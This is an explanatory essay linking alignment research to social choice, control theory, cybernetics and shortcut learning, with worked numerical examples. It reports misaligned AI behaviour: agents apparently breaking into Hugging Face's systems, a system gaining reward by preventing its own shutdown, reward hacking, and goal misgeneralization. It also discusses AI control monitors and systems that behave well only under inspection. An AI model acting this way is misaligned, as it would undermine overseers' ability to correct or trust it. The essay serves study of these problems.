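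Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question in detail, answer it cautiously or refuse. People prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one 60% of the time and to the refusal 55% of the time, and they prefer the cautious answer to the refusal 70% of the time. Suppose also that the engineers' sample happens to include two wordings of the refusal.

| Answer | Borda score, one refusal | Borda score, two refusals |
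|---|---|---|
| Detailed | (60 + 55) / 2 = 57.5% | (60 + 55 + 55) / 3 = 56.7% |
| Cautious | (40 + 70) / 2 = 55% | (40 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 60% |

Adding the second refusal puts the cautious answer first, although nobody's opinion has changed. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard Bradley–Terry training has this defect, and proposed giving less weight to answers that have many similar alternatives. The two refusals would then share roughly the weight that one had before, and the detailed answer would rank first again. This remedy requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

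The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the identity behind the Borda result in 1929 while studying how to rank players in tournaments. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and others restated it in 1969, 1983 and 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then applied it to the training of chatbots, after statisticians and mathematicians had been rediscovering it for decades.

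### Whose preferences count

Bradley and Terry's formula treats disagreement as noise around one true score. If people disagree because they want different things, the Borda result implies that training a reward model amounts to holding an election under Borda's rule, which is one voting rule among many. Borda's rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and critics object that this rewards blandness.

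In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) called on alignment researchers to use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, to help decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. They noted that computer scientists had held a regular workshop on computational social choice since 2006 but had done little to connect it to the alignment of modern AI systems.

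Researchers have since responded to the call mostly with theorems. If everybody prefers one answer to another, any standard voting rule will rank the preferred answer higher. Luise Ge and colleagues, for example, proved that a reward model which adds up fixed features of an answer, each with a learned weight, can rank the preferred answer lower. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and the weights that fit many of the others may get a unanimous one wrong.

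Pooling people's comparisons also hides how strongly they feel. Suppose a third of people choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the other two thirds choose A 30% of the time. Overall, people choose A exactly half the time, so the reward model gives the answers equal scores. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, A is 2.20 points better than B for the first group and 0.85 points worse for the second, so on average A is about 0.17 points better. Pooled comparisons therefore can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average reward. Asking each person to make two comparisons instead of one can, under some conditions, recover the distribution of preferences. Even then, an average means something only if one person's points are worth the same as another's, which economists have long disputed.

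Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with two thirds of people preferring A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can represent these preferences. Nash learning from human feedback looks, without using scores, for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In this case, that mixture gives each answer a third of the time. For a fixed list of answers, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced it in the 1960s, and others have since rediscovered it under at least two more names.

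### What the older fields had not done

Part of what was new is scale. Rust's model had a handful of unknown costs. In 2024 Google researchers reported using inverse reinforcement learning to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. The inference is old, but the engineering is new, because methods that solve for every state exactly could not have handled a problem this large.

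Learned features are a more substantial addition. Rust chose mileage as the relevant variable, and a voting theorist usually starts with a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model has to learn which aspects of a text matter and score answers that nobody has compared. The unanimity failure results from using learned features, since it doesn't arise when every answer has a separate score. Learned features also make much of the gaming of learned rewards possible, because a system can look for answers unlike any that people judged.

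In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues changed the problem by defining the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine both act and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Unlike Zurcher, who was just running his buses, the person knows that the machine is learning from her and can choose actions that teach it.

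Suppose a woman values curry at 5 points and soup at 4. Soup is sold next door, but curry is a ten-minute walk away, and the walk lowers its value to her by 2 points, so she buys soup. From this choice, a machine can infer only that she doesn't prefer curry by more than 2 points. Suppose instead she knows that the machine will have whichever meal she picks today delivered to her for the next twenty days. Walking for curry gives her 3 points today and 100 later, while soup gives her 4 today and 80 later, so she walks. She would do so even if she preferred curry by only 0.1 points. A machine that accounts for the fact that she is teaching it can learn much more from her choice. A machine that takes the choice at face value will infer that she prefers curry by more than 2 points, when the real difference is 1.

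The assistance game also has precursors. By the early 1970s, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had developed an economic theory of teams, whose members share a goal but have different information. The assistance game's main contribution is to add a member who has to learn the goal itself from another's behaviour, which Marschak and Radner did not study.

The assumption of a shared reward holds best for one person and one machine. When thousands of people with conflicting preferences train a single chatbot, each of them may gain by misleading it. Someone who knows how the model combines comparisons can help their favourite answer by always voting against its strongest rival, even when the other answer in the comparison is worse. Voting theorists have long known that Borda's rule is vulnerable to this tactic, and Borda is said to have replied to the objection that he intended his scheme only for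 honest men.

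## Control theory, cybernetics and safe reinforcement learning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned that people might be too slow to stop a machine with the wrong objective before it does much harm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he noted that learning programs could already beat the people who wrote them at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that people may not understand such a machine's methods until long after it has finished its task. He compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

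Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a fast machine once they have started it, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". An imperfect purpose is less dangerous when someone can correct it along the way. In one of his examples, which would now be called reward hacking, a machine that learns from war games with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes that the article overlaps strongly with the site's discussions of AI risk.

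### Steering by feedback

Control engineers study how to correct a system while it runs. A controller measures the system's state, compares it with a goal and adjusts its inputs, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. Since 2023, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, and elsewhere have also used "AI control" to mean preventing an untrusted AI system from doing damage even if it tries to, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. This newer sense refers to supervising a possible adversary, and anyone who applies a theorem from control theory to it because of the shared word commits the jingle fallacy.

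Reinforcement learning is control in the engineering sense. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, divided control problems into tracking problems, where the controller holds a level or follows a given path, and optimal control problems, where it maximises or minimises some total. It is hard to specify the right path for every limb of a walking robot, but a designer can ask the robot to move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. Inverse optimal control, which the last section compared with reward learning, infers the objective from the behaviour.

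Most adaptive methods for optimal control first estimated a model of the system and then computed a control rule from it. Reinforcement learning can skip the model. An algorithm called Q-learning keeps an estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of an action, and after each step makes the correction

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + β[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions *b* available there, and β sets the size of the correction. If the old estimate is 5, the reward 1, γ 0.9 and the best next estimate 6, the term in brackets is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. With β at 0.5, the new estimate is 5.7. Sutton and colleagues added that these methods closely resembled one by Jalali and Ferguson in the control literature, and that the two groups had worked independently. Reinforcement learning researchers were therefore reinventing parts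 of control theory before anybody wrote about alignment.

Discussions of AI governance have returned to the difference between tracking a target and optimising a reward. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem wrote that the people monitoring the agents, much like Wiener's patient, had little idea what was happening until well afterwards. It argues that a feedback controller corrects a system that leaves its target, whereas a reward maximiser has no target, so nothing corrects it when the reward diverges from people's real aims.

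A tracking controller stops pushing when it reaches its target, which limits the harm a bad proxy can do. Alignment researchers have looked for similar limits. Quantilizers, for example, pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. But a controller corrects only the gap between its sensor reading and its target. If somebody puts a lamp next to a thermostat, the lamp will warm the sensor, and the room will stay cold while the controller registers no error.

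### Safe exploration and side effects

Q-learning converges on the best control rule if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A car learning this way would have to try steering into a wall. Amodei and colleagues listed "safe exploration" and "avoiding negative side effects" among their concrete problems in AI safety. They borrowed the idea of safe exploration openly, acknowledging that there was already a large literature on it.

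An older tool suits both problems. In a constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman treated at book length in 1999, every action has a cost *c* as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit *d*:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

Suppose the robot's short route earns 10 points a trip but breaks a vase on 10% of trips, while its long route earns 8 points and breaks none. If the designer subtracts a penalty for each broken vase, the routes tie at a penalty of 20, because 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8. The robot always takes the short route when the penalty is lower and the long one when it is higher. If the designer instead limits breakages to 5% of trips, the best policy takes each route half the time and earns an average of 9 points. No penalty makes this mixture score higher than both routes. Alignment researchers did this translation themselves in 2019, when Alex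 Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration.

The limit applies to an average, which may be acceptable when the harm is a broken vase but not when it is an injured pedestrian. Someone also has to specify the cost, whereas researchers on side effects wanted a general measure that would cover side effects nobody had thought of. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising a system for making states unreachable that it could have reached if it had done nothing. A broken vase can't be restored, so the system is penalised for breaking one even if the designer never mentioned vases. Like the penalty for disturbing the room, this one is sometimes wrong, because it also applies to breaking eggs for an omelette.

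Control engineers had long used reachability analysis to find the states from which a system can avoid disaster, but they usually know which states are disasters. Krakovna's proposal adds an attempt to do without that knowledge by penalizing the loss of any option.

### A car and a wall

A car that travels at speed *v* and can brake at *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², this is 100/10 = 10 metres. A safety filter can let a learning algorithm control the car until it is 10 metres from a wall, then override the algorithm and brake fully, so the car won't hit the wall whatever mistakes the algorithm makes before that point. At 20 m/s, the filter has to act at 40 metres.

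Full braking at the last moment is unpleasant for passengers. Control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s, can spread the braking out. Let *D* be the distance to the wall and let *h* = *D* − *v*²/10 be the safety margin in metres. The filter requires that the margin never shrink faster than in proportion to its own size:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

With α set to 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, this means braking at 5(1 − *h*/10) m/s² or more. At that speed, the filter requires no braking at 20 metres, 2.5 m/s² at 15 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 10 metres. When the algorithm chooses too little braking, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies the condition.

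These guarantees assume that the filter has accurate information about the car's state and a correct model of how it brakes. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², a car that starts braking 10 metres from the wall hits it at about 7 m/s. If the brakes work but the sensor overstates the distance by a metre, the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s. Engineers allow for such errors by adding margins, and reachability analysis can assume the worst possible disturbance throughout. However, the computation required by the standard methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

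Language models lack most of what the filter needs. Nobody has an equation for how a reader will respond to an answer, and no sensor can measure harm directly. Researchers have borrowed the methods anyway. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained a chatbot to maximise the first score subject to a limit on the second. In 2024 Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue applied a barrier function to a language model's choice of words, using a separate classifier to judge whether the text was still acceptable. Both methods constrain a trained network's judgement of the text. Because that network can misjudge the actual harm, the guarantee is much weaker than the one for the car.

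The idea may be more useful for conversations than for single answers. Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac argued in 2024 that AI safety researchers should study the feedback loop between people and AI systems, as control engineers do. Advice that is harmless in itself can still lead a user towards a situation that is hard to get out of, just as an undamaged car 9 metres from a wall can already be certain to hit it.

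### What a good regulator needs

Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, published his law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose twelve disturbances can affect a system and its regulator has three responses. If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below 12/3 = 4. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety", which omits the condition that each response must turn different disturbances into different outcomes. An off switch that leads to the same safe outcome whatever the disturbance doesn't meet this condition, so that single response is enough.

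Conant and Ashby (1970) made a more famous claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They said they had proved that regulating a system requires making a model of it, and that a successful brain must therefore model its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents the result as a stronger version of requisite variety. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations. The theorem itself is that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states.

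"Optimal" here means that the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, so they vary as little as possible. A regulator might sometimes take one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. If the two outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time, their entropy is 0.97 bits. By choosing the action with the more common outcome more often, the regulator could make the split 70–30 and lower the entropy to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby remove this as unnecessary complexity, which leaves one action for each state.

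By this standard, a greenhouse roof that is always shut is a model of the weather, because it keeps the plants dry whether or not it rains and "always shut" is a constant function of the weather. The measure of success is also odd, since a regulator that killed all the plants every year would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Conant and Ashby admitted that only the optimal regulators that aren't needlessly complex must be models, so "every" in their title is wrong by their own account.

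The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published for linear systems in 1976, is a narrower theorem that does require something like a model. Suppose a car needs 4 extra units of thrust to hold its speed on a hill. A cruise control that adds 2 units for every 1 m/s of lost speed will settle at 2 m/s too slow, because it needs the error to produce the thrust. If the controller also keeps a running total of past errors and adds thrust in proportion to it, the error can fall to zero while the stored total supplies the 4 units. To cancel a constant disturbance reliably, the controller has to contain something that can produce a constant signal of its own.

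Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that do tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) address these cases by redefining "model". They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on new evidence. But the beliefs may be trivial, and because the observer chooses both the interpretation and the goal, two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

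### Wentworth's repair

Alignment researchers care about the good regulator theorem because they want to know, before anybody builds a capable AI system, what must be inside it. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the 1970 proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model. Even when the regulator has indirect evidence instead, the argument shows only that a good regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the state. It might do something else internally.

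Wentworth gave the regulator two rounds of information and a limited memory so that it would need a real model. Suppose someone reads a weather report in the morning and can keep only a short note. If she only has to decide later whether to carry an umbrella, and would do so when the chance of rain is above 50%, the note can be a plain yes or no. But if she will also be offered bets at odds she doesn't yet know, the note has to record the probability itself. A bet that costs 70p and pays £1 if it rains is worth taking at 80% but not at 60%, although she would carry an umbrella in both cases. If two different reports both imply 80%, she should write the same note for each, since recording the difference would waste space.

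In the general result, the regulator's memory must be equivalent to its probabilities for the system's state, given what it has observed. This holds if the regulator decides optimally, has to remember early information, remembers as little as possible and may face enough different decisions. The last condition matters most, because a regulator with one fixed job can remember much less.

Statisticians would call the note a minimal sufficient statistic, the least one can keep without losing anything relevant, and control engineers would call it a belief state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) explains that the classical results show an optimal controller can work from belief states, but not that it must. Wentworth's new contribution is a set of conditions under which it must.

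### Agents that contain world models

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved theorems of this kind for learning agents. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. For example, an agent that packs an umbrella whenever the barometer falls does well until someone tampers with the barometer. To handle the tampering, it has to learn that air pressure moves the needle and that moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

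Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Their method for extracting it can be pictured with a sticky door. A robot has to try the door 100 times, and may either press a red button first and then have the door open at most 60 times, or press a blue button first and then have it open more than 60 times. A competent robot presses blue if the door opens more than about 60% of the time. Repeating the question with other numbers reveals where the robot switches colours, and hence how often the door opens. The error is at most

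√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))),

where *P* is the true probability, *n* is the greatest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible one.

If the door opens 70% of the time and *n* is 101, a perfect agent's choices reveal that probability to within 6.5 percentage points. If the agent succeeds half as often as it could, the margin is 9.2 points. Raising *n* to 10,001 reduces the second margin to 0.9 points, so competence at long tasks matters more than reliability. But if an agent pursues only the immediate next state, its choices show which action makes an outcome more likely but not how likely that outcome is.

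The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent is at least somewhat competent at every goal in the required set. In their experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, all the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover an accurate model on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state, and reduced the number of goals they must be competent at. Agents with narrower abilities reveal less about their environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an agent reveals when it is optimal for a single reward function.

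The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a model only in the sense that an outsider could work out the model from the agent's choices, just as somebody who always picks the faster of two routes reveals the journey times. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that in such proofs the agent also receives its task as an explicit input, and instead studies what an agent must remember when it has to infer its situation.

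Recovering beliefs from choices is an old idea. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they assigned probabilities to events and maximised expected utility. Those probabilities may be badly wrong, because the axioms require consistent preferences, not successful choices. The newer theorems add a link between performing well on many tasks and having accurate beliefs about the world. If this link holds for real systems, overseers could extract predictions from a system that knows more than they do.

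### Off switches

Engineers have long fitted machines with emergency stops and manual overrides, and a lift doesn't behave differently because it has a stop button. A general agent of the kind Richens and colleagues describe might, because the people who could switch it off are part of its environment, and succeeding at long tasks could depend on what they will do.

Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, showed why this is hard to achieve with rewards. Suppose a system expects 10 points for finishing its task. If it gets 5 points for shutting down when somebody presses the button, it gains by preventing the press, and if it gets 15, it gains by getting someone to press it. Stuart Armstrong had suggested making the rewards for finishing and shutting down equal,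 but then the system has no reason to keep the button working. The paper concluded that no proposal so far met all its requirements.

A simpler problem is that repeated interruptions can distort what a system learns, and older algorithms turned out to help with this. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for sorting parcels in the yard and 6 for sorting them in the hall, and an operator turns it back on half its trips to the yard. An algorithm called Sarsa, which learns from the actions the robot actually takes, would value setting out for the yard at 5. The robot would then go to the hall instead, in effect learning to avoid its operator. Q-learning assumes the best next action will follow, even when the operator intervenes, so it values the yard at 10 and the robot keeps going there. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proved in 2016 that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that a small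 change makes Sarsa so too. Neither algorithm plans ahead using a model of the operator.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and the two colleagues who proposed the assistance game with them also studied when a system that does plan ahead would leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, *U*. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let her decide. If she knows *U* and chooses sensibly, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the value of the better of the other two options. Say *U* is 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm.

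The statistician I. J. Good had proved the same inequality in 1967, when he showed that a rational person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the person's decision. Unreliable evidence is worth less, so the result weakens if the person makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot should wait only if *e* is below 40%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time. This kind of deference therefore disappears as the robot becomes confident, even if it is wrong.

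Control theory already allows for opponents, since reachability analysis can include a worst-case disturbance. But that opponent is outside the machine, and the engineer designs the controller to withstand it. In alignment, the system under control may itself predict what the controller will do, and it may know the rule for when people will intervene. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it doesn't consider evidence that comes from an agent with its own plan. These older results therefore leave open the problem of an agent that models its controller and can act on its predictions.

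An off switch also needs someone who is watching, has the authority to press it and won't lose her job for doing so. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that safety belongs to the whole system of machines, operators, managers and regulators, and that accidents often happen when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and turned off the engines. Leveson traces many accidents to a controller whose model of the process no longer matches the process, which in effect makes the good regulator slogan a design requirement instead of a theorem. Roel Dobbe has applied her work to AI, and in 2025 he criticised the International AI Safety Report for treating safety in mainly technical terms. The same criticism applies to much alignment research, including the off-switch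 game, which has one human player and leaves out employers and deadlines. System safety engineers have less experience with components that might behave well only during inspections. They need to study that problem with alignment researchers, who in turn need their methods.

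## Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization

An inspection can mislead even when its subject hides nothing. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans seemed to understand people's questions and tapped out the answers with his hoof. Investigators found that he was responding to slight changes in the questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), machine-learning researchers now use "Clever Hans" for a model that solves its task with unintended cues.

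### Shortcuts in image classifiers

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated the stars from the moons in training, so the data gave no indication of which rule people intended.

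Larger networks do the same. Some recognise cows by the grass around them and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. One classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data, but much less well in X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

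Researchers already had names for parts of this problem. Distribution shift is the change in the data, here from shapes in fixed corners to shapes anywhere. Underspecification means that several rules fit the training data equally well, as shape and position did (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Causal confusion, also called causal misidentification, is the version that affects machines that learn by imitation (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*). Suppose a light on a car's dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A machine that copies her may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts her recorded behaviour almost perfectly, but a machine that followed it would never start braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation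 Histories* (2020) describes a common form, the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is the previous action.

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut learning was not new in principle and listed several of its earlier names, so they borrowed the idea with credit.

### The CoinRun experiment

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah proposed the name. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had been calling it "objective robustness failure" before they adopted his term in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

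"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

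Counting coins hides much of this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin.

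Some variation in the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level did well wherever the coin was placed.

The CoinRun agent scored badly even though its reward function was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. In reward hacking, by contrast, an agent scores well on a flawed reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems at once.

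### Is it shortcut learning in an agent?

The CoinRun result is easy to describe in older terms. "Run right" is a shortcut, the training levels underspecified the task, moving the coin was a distribution shift, and more varied data is a standard remedy. Langosco and colleagues also say that their environments are underspecified.

Conversely, Shah and colleagues also treat the shortcuts of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. One program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to label an image malignant if it contained a ruler, so they say its goal could be read as detecting rulers. Another classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, so on their reading its goal was detecting snow. If a classifier's rule counts as a goal, goal misgeneralization is close to a synonym for shortcut learning.

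The usual reply is that goal misgeneralization covers only failures in which the system stays competent. Shah and colleagues call it a strict subset of generalization failures, and one of their examples shows why the subset might matter. An agent in a simulated 3D world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck and lost few points. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

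Classifiers can also do worse than chance, however. The snow classifier would misclassify nearly every husky in snow and nearly every wolf on grass. Geirhos and colleagues had also observed that networks generalise in directions people did not intend, rather than simply failing to generalise. The more important difference is that an agent's choices affect what happens to it next, whereas a classifier's mistake about one photograph doesn't change the next. An agent can therefore use all its skill to move a long way towards a bad outcome.

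*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but with an emphasis on shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is always in the top left corner. If it memorises a series of turns, it has learned a shortcut policy and will get lost in a new maze. If it can find its way to that corner in any maze, it behaves as if it had learned the wrong reward. This distinction is real, but it depends on being able to say that the mouse has the corner as its goal.

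### Whether a goal is there

Shah and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as if it had goals when that helps to explain its behaviour. They therefore don't require a goal to exist inside the network. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view the system as performing the corresponding task well, so many goals may fit the same behaviour.

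In CoinRun, for example, the agent might have learned to run right or to run towards the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates. The part of the system that acts had therefore learned a different proxy from the part that evaluates, so it is misleading to speak of the system's "goal" as a single thing stored in the network.

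They also tried to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compared how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some destination with how probable it would be if the agent were following a simple reflex, such as turning whenever it faces a wall. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered because the agent had started somewhere unfamiliar. This shows that the definition can separate the two failures in a small grid. But the researchers generated the paths by rule to imitate each failure, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

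Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim of the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. They argue that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains its performance. The same caution applies to crediting a model with a goal. If "go right unless something is in the way" predicts everything the CoinRun agent does, calling that rule a goal adds nothing to the explanation.

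Describing an agent by its goals does sometimes let us predict more. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that none of the agents had trained on. For each agent, they gave each of the 24 objects a score and predicted the agent's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which engineers also use to train reward models. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' training had given them no reason to have consistent preferences among these objects, so this is good evidence that goals can be a useful summary of behaviour.

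The agents' goals were still defined by features such as shape and colour. Brown and Young found that their agents generally favoured shape over colour, and they attribute this to their type of network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, and it favoured colour. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Researchers on shortcuts already try to explain differences of this kind. Brown and Young used only one network design, one training algorithm and one training run for each agent, so their result may not hold for language models.

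### Does the distinction predict anything?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contains a prediction that does depend on the distinction between failures of capability and failures of goal. Suppose an agent plans its route using a learned map and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. With a better map, it will get lost less often, but if its estimate of reward is wrong, it will also reach the wrong place more efficiently. Someone who tracked only average performance under changed conditions would expect better planning to help and would not foresee the greater harm.

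*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and the model learned to favour that position. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but "position shortcut" describes it just as well.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports on an agent that could search the web or run Python code. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions, which call for search, rose from about 45% to 75%. The agent also came to associate an irrelevant cue with searching, and this carried over to mathematics questions. Its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%, and it learned no such cue for Python. This suggests that agents form shortcuts for skills they have learned well. If so, shortcut learning may itself require competence, in which case competence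 doesn't distinguish goal misgeneralization from it. But the evidence comes from only two tools, which the agent used for different kinds of question.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an older remedy, minimax regret, also works. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce such a mouse. After release, the cheese may always be elsewhere. Minimax regret trains the mouse on the mazes where its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. Here, those would be the mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

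In the experiments, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly. The regret-based methods also rely on the designer being able to create the rare mazes and reward the mouse correctly in them.

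Their guarantee for minimax regret limits the shortfall in every maze, whatever the cause, so it covers a mouse that gets lost as well as one that runs to the wrong place. It does not use the concept of a goal. The arithmetic for ordinary training also applies to a classifier whose training images show 99% of wolves in snow.

### Deceptive alignment and trojans

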